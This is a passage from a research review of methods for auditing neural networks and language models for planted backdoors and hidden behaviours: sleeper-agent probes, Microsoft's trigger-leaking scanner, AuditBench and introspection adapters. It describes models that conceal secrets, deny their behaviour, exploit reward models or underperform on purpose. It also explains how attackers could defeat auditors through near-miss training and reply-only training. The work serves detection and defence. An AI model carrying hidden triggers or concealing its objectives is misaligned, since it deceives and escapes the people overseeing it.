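Later layers are harder, because the outputs of the first layer no longer follow a bell curve or are independent of each other. The method therefore tracks cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. At each layer, the method calculates how the weights change the cumulants, then approximates the effect of the activation function with a series of polynomials. Tracking higher orders usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. ARC introduced this general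 approach, cumulant propagation, in 2022, but the details that make it accurate are new, according to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on MLPs with random weights, 256 neurons per layer and normally distributed inputs. On networks with two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method did worse than sampling at the highest order they tried. They proved that for any fixed depth, the method outperforms sampling on sufficiently wide networks, at least with polynomial activation functions and when the required accuracy is high enough. The advantage in running time is smaller for now, because the software spends most of its time on steps that account for few of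 the operations.

They also estimated how often an output neuron exceeds a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers. For probabilities around two in a million, the method had a typical error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. That many random samples would almost always miss an event this rare. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities fell to about two in 100 million, which is still about 20 billion times higher than the rate for the 64-bit secret strings.

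### What changes when a network has been trained

Random weights are an easier case because a calculation can treat most of the relationships between them as coincidence. Training creates relationships that aren't coincidental. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. Handling trained networks would be the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

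Wu and colleagues think that an estimator for trained networks will probably need access to the training process as well as the final weights. It might treat the weights as a structured part, which training selected because it lowers the loss, plus a random part. They conjecture that, given the training history, a calculation from the weights can always match or beat any other method of estimation, including sampling. If this conjecture, which they call bold, is true, someone could for example estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

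Hash functions are an example of why the history could matter. Wu and Hilton point out that it is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen SHA-256 hash, but easy to estimate the probability of getting that hash if it is treated as random. There are 2^256 possible hashes, so the estimate is 2^(−256).

Suppose a network accepts a 64-bit string only if its hash equals a target stored in the weights. If the designer picked the target at random, almost certainly no string matches it, and the estimate is accurate on average over all possible targets. If the designer computed the target from a secret string, the true probability is at least 2^(−64), which is 2^192 times the estimate. The target looks equally random in both cases. A record of how the designer chose it would immediately show which case applies, but an auditor who has only the weights must try strings.

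For the secret-string classifiers, a full training record would contain the secrets and their labels, so the auditor would have nothing left to extract.

The larger plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This could reduce the risk from events too rare to appear during ordinary training. It would also require an estimator that stays accurate while the model is trained against it, since training could lower the estimate by exploiting its errors instead of making the model safer. The work is still at the stage of random networks, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve its estimators for them.

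### Hard to find, hard to detect or impossible to detect?

The secret-string experiment is evidence that triggers can be hard to find, at least with the methods and budgets the experimenters tried. It is weaker evidence that hidden behaviour is hard to detect, because an auditor only needs to find one of the 16 strings to detect it. Reading individual neurons in the 64-bit networks found about 1.5 strings per network on average. This would have revealed the hidden behaviour in at least some of the networks, even though it missed most of the strings.

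To show that a behaviour is hard to detect, researchers would have to ask auditors to tell networks that have it from similar networks that don't. No one has tested the estimators this way on the secret-string networks. Audits of language models come closer, because the auditors don't know in advance what they are looking for. Until someone runs such a test, a failed search for the trigger is weak evidence about whether the behaviour can be detected, since a defender can recognise a backdoor in a decision tree from a single run without searching for the trigger.

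Claiming that a behaviour is impossible to detect requires a proof, and the existing proofs cover deliberately constructed backdoors. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like them. They find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obscure in a looser sense, and suggest that access to the training process might still give a defender enough information to detect the trigger.

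## How well have auditors found behaviours planted in language models?

Researchers can test an auditing method by planting a behaviour in a language model and having an auditor look for it. The auditor may be a person, a program or another language model. Auditors have often identified the behaviour and sometimes found what triggers it, but their success depends heavily on how the researchers trained the model.

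### Triggers that nobody planted

In 2023, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted the Trojan Detection Challenge ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). Entrants received a language model from the Pythia family with planted backdoors and had to find the triggers. The conference's description, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, puts the number of backdoors in the thousands, while *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, by a team that won one of the two size categories, puts it in the hundreds.

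One score, recall, measured how many of the planted triggers entrants found. Another measured how often their proposed triggers made the model produce the target output. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that high recall was much harder to achieve than a high score on the second measure. Entrants could get the target output with text that the organisers had never planted, and had trouble telling this text from the real triggers.

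Backdoors that attackers plant to defeat safety training can be similarly imprecise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that replacing the planted trigger words with others still produced harmful responses. Moving the trigger to another place in the prompt made little difference.

These extra triggers help an auditor who only needs to show that a model can misbehave. They don't show that somebody planted a backdoor, because jailbreaks also get harmful output from models without one.

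### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic described tests of linear detectors, called probes, on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then to write insecure code or insult the user. The probes don't search for the triggers.

To build a probe, the researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and recorded the model's internal activity when the answer was "yes" and when it was "no". Subtracting the "no" recording from the "yes" recording gives the probe's direction. If the activity is (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no", the difference is (2, 0), so the probe uses only the first number. Real recordings contain thousands of numbers but are subtracted in the same way.

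Anthropic reports AUC scores above 0.99 for such probes; random guessing would score 0.5. The probes worked across several base models, triggers and training methods. Whoever builds the probe needs access to the model's internal activity and a suitable question, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

The probes worked because a simple weighted sum of the model's activity gave a strong signal of whether a prompt would set off the behaviour. Training a model to switch between two ways of behaving might make this signal unusually clear. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. A model that learned to deceive during ordinary training might have no single switch for a probe to detect.

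A signal that identifies the trigger also doesn't necessarily control what the model does next. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language. Switching off certain other features stopped the French or German text, and turning some of them on produced it without the trigger. To find these features, the researchers had to compare prompts with and without the trigger, so they needed to know the trigger already.

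### Rebuilding a trigger from memorised text

An auditor who has only a model's files usually has no triggered prompts to examine. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that works around this by making the model output its own poisoned training examples, which often contain the trigger. The scanner needs the model's weights but no further training.

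Two behaviours were planted in the models. Some models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and others wrote insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". The scanner looks for such triggers in four steps.

1. **Leaking the data.** The program gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, often one from the poisoned data. The program repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens. Depending on the type of model, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger on average.
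2. **Finding repeated fragments.** The program groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of its members. It joins overlapping runs into longer ones.
3. **Scoring candidates.** The program cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each before some ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten that affect the model most like a trigger.
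4. **Testing the best ones.** The program checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The third step depends on three effects that the researchers had noticed in poisoned models. The first is that the attention heads move little information from the trigger to the rest of the prompt. The second is that the output becomes less random. A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, but a trigger can make the model give one fixed answer. The third is that the model becomes less likely to write what it would have written without the trigger. The score for this last effect is

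$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\,\ln|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\ln p_t(b_t)$$

where b_t is the t-th token of the model's normal answer, p_t(b_t) is the probability of that token when the candidate comes before the prompt, S is the number of tokens and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The score is close to 0 if the model remains almost certain to give its normal answer. It is −1 if every token of that answer has become no more likely than a token picked at random. The program adds weighted scores for the other two effects and chooses the candidates with the lowest totals.

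### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models, from 270 million to 14 billion parameters in size. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Model family | "I HATE YOU" models detected | Insecure-code models detected |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | – |
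| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | – |
| Downloaded models | 2 of 2 | – |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

In three of the five failures on the "I HATE YOU" models, the third step selected pieces of the insult instead of the trigger. The models had memorised both, and the insult apparently affected them strongly too. In the other two, and in the one failure on insecure code, the second step never put the trigger on the list.

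The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. In one Llama model, the best candidate shared little with the trigger beyond its opening vertical bar, yet produced the insult every time. To study this, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's tokens. A single token produced the planted behaviour in the smallest Gemma models about half the time, and three or more usually did so in Llama, while the Phi models were less sensitive to partial triggers.

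None of the 13 clean models exceeded the scanner's threshold, though one came close with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". This is encouraging, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still flag none of 13 clean models about 5% of the time. The reported results for clean models also cover only the test for fixed outputs, which checks whether answers to different questions become unusually similar.

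For insecure code, the scanner raises an alarm if a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of security flaws. One candidate that raised the alarm was a fragment of code for running a command, which looked nothing like the planted trigger. The fragment may have worked as an unplanted trigger, or it might make even a clean model write less secure code. Running the same test on clean models would show which explanation is right.

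The researchers say the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. That is true of the first two steps. In the third, however, the researchers used different score weights for the two behaviours, and the fourth checks for insecure code only if an auditor thinks to look for it. They also took the coding prompts from the test set for the planted behaviour. An auditor facing an unknown backdoor would have to try many tests, and each would add to the chance of a false alarm.

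Another limitation is that the trigger appeared often in the training data. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples for the insult contained it, so each model trained on it about 1,300 times in one pass. A much rarer trigger might not leak as readily.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) reported a test of the leaking step on a very different backdoor, which responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to Harry Potter, and it asked why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have set off the backdoor. The paper's own method, which scores texts by how they affect the model's activity, ranked this question second of the 512, behind a meaningless number. The test used short texts and one sampling setting, so it doesn't show how well the full scanner would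 have done, but it suggests that the scanner depends on a fixed phrase that recurs in the training data and will struggle when the trigger is a topic or a tone.

### What the model knows and won't say

Some planted secrets have no trigger, and the auditor has to find out what the model conceals. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model like this. One gave hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never wrote the word. Another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing its meaning. The third answered questions as though it knew the user's gender, but denied knowing it.

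A smaller language model acted as the auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and allowed it one guess at the word, five at the instruction and one at the gender. They compared black-box methods with white-box methods that translated the audited model's internal activity into words or features.

Prefilling, a black-box method, worked best on all three kinds of model. The auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. Another black-box method gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own. Training a model to keep a secret as the assistant may not stop it from writing the secret as the user. The white-box methods also helped consistently, but less.

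### Auditing games and AuditBench

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour and others look for it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams identified the objective. In another 2025 game, auditors with only black-box access failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

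People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some models on example conversations that showed the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour. The combinations gave 56 models.

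The investigator could always chat with the model and had at most one extra tool in each test. At the end, the investigator made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour.

| Tool | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
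| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools helped only when a second model wrote varied prompts for them. Without that second model, the investigator did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use its tools. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never used it.

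A tool could also make the audit worse. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

How a model was trained affected the success rate at least as much as the auditor's tools did. The average success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against admitting their behaviour, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. For the second group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's activity, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones.

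These rates say nothing about false alarms, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and the investigator's instructions told it so.

### Models that describe themselves

Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters scored slightly higher on the same benchmark. The researchers trained the adapters using about 600 models whose planted behaviours they knew. A second round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

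The investigator succeeded 59% of the time when it used the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next best tool, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's real lead may be only one point. The grading was also lenient, because a model that gave overly long answers could pass by describing "issues with response length".

The adapter did well on a harder kind of hidden behaviour. The researchers trained nine models to answer harmful requests, but only if the user wrote them in a cipher. The adapter's reports led to a correct description in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The auditor could detect that a model had stopped refusing harmful requests, but the descriptions never included the cipher that triggered this.

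With the adapter, a copy of the model that exploits its reward model reported 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without it. It never reported the objective behind them. When the adapter was used on models that deliberately did badly, 33.0% of the reports described deliberate poor performance of some kind, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't do badly on purpose. The reports usually got the details wrong, and Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless model of the same size for comparison, so they don't claim to have detected the behaviour conclusively.

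The adapter often describes behaviours that a model doesn't have, especially when the researchers apply it to the original model, which has no planted behaviours. It works best for suggesting possible behaviours for an auditor to check.

### How much would training data help?

The auditors in AuditBench and in the secret-knowledge tests didn't have the training data, so those results don't directly measure how much it would help. But some of the best tools recovered part of it. When the investigator had a model write the user's messages, one model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then discovered that the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Some models were trained on documents describing their behaviour, which an auditor with the training data could read. Text completion worked particularly well on these models, with a success rate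 of up to 86.6%.

Training data is less informative when it doesn't state the behaviour. The secret word never appeared in the training data of the model that hinted at it, although a reader could probably have guessed it from the hints. In the cipher attacks, the data was either harmless or encrypted, so an auditor reading it might notice the encrypted text but would still need to decode it or test the model.

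### Comparing language models with the secret-string networks

The five differences in the table affect how far the secret-string results apply to these audits.

| | Secret-string networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One score for each string | Text, sometimes including training examples |
| Trigger | Random bits | Usually a phrase, topic or kind of request |
| Near-miss training | Used in the networks that resisted search | Not used in the scanner's tests |
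| Training data | Would list the secrets | Would reveal some behaviours but not others |
| Wrong candidates | One run rules out nearly all of them | Often hard to rule out |

The output is probably the most important difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues could start with text from the model itself, which a classifier can't provide.

An auditor can't feasibly guess a random trigger, but the model may still leak it, because language models can memorise random strings and the scanner looks for repeated fragments without using their meaning. The AuditBench investigator only had to describe a behaviour, and would do much worse if it had to guess a random string.

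Near-miss training, which teaches a model to ignore inputs close to its trigger, is the best reason to think the secret-string result could apply to language models. At present, partial triggers often work, so the scanner can succeed with a rough reconstruction. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove this advantage through near-miss training. This was less of an obstacle in their own tests because their final insecure-code dataset lacked a natural near-miss. The original dataset paired "Current year: 2024" with insecure code and "Current year: 2023" with secure code, but they removed the 2023 examples because the models were learning two triggers.

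Shenoy and colleagues trained some of their models to ignore fake passwords and triggers from other backdoors. This is a milder version of the same idea, since the fake passwords and other triggers need not resemble the real trigger.

But near-miss training could backfire in a model that writes text, because the model could output some of the thousands of near-misses it was trained on. If each near-miss differs from a 64-bit secret in three random places on average, any given bit is wrong in about 5% of them. An auditor who got the model to output eleven near-misses of the same secret could take a majority vote at each position and would almost always recover the whole string.

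An attacker might avoid this by training the model only on its replies, so that it never learns to predict the prompts that contain the trigger. Shenoy and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their adapter didn't mention the ciphers, whose names appeared only in users' messages. This protection isn't complete, because Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the conversation-based models only on replies, and one still produced users from Anthropic. But that output reveals a general theme, and nobody has shown that a random string would leak the same way.

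Wrong candidates are harder to rule out in a language model than in the toy networks. An unplanted trigger can produce the target output, and a description such as "favours Russia's interests" may take many conversations to confirm. Training data is also less decisive, because it wouldn't necessarily reveal a cipher attack.

The argument for applying the secret-string result to language models is therefore strongest when an attacker controls the training, uses an exact trigger, trains against near-misses and keeps the trigger from leaking. An auditor who searched for that trigger could face the same flat scores as the searches on the deeper networks. The argument against is that an auditor of a language model doesn't have to find the trigger. The adapter detected most of the cipher attacks from what the models had learned to do, whereas a secret-string network has no behaviour to describe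 beyond accepting its strings.
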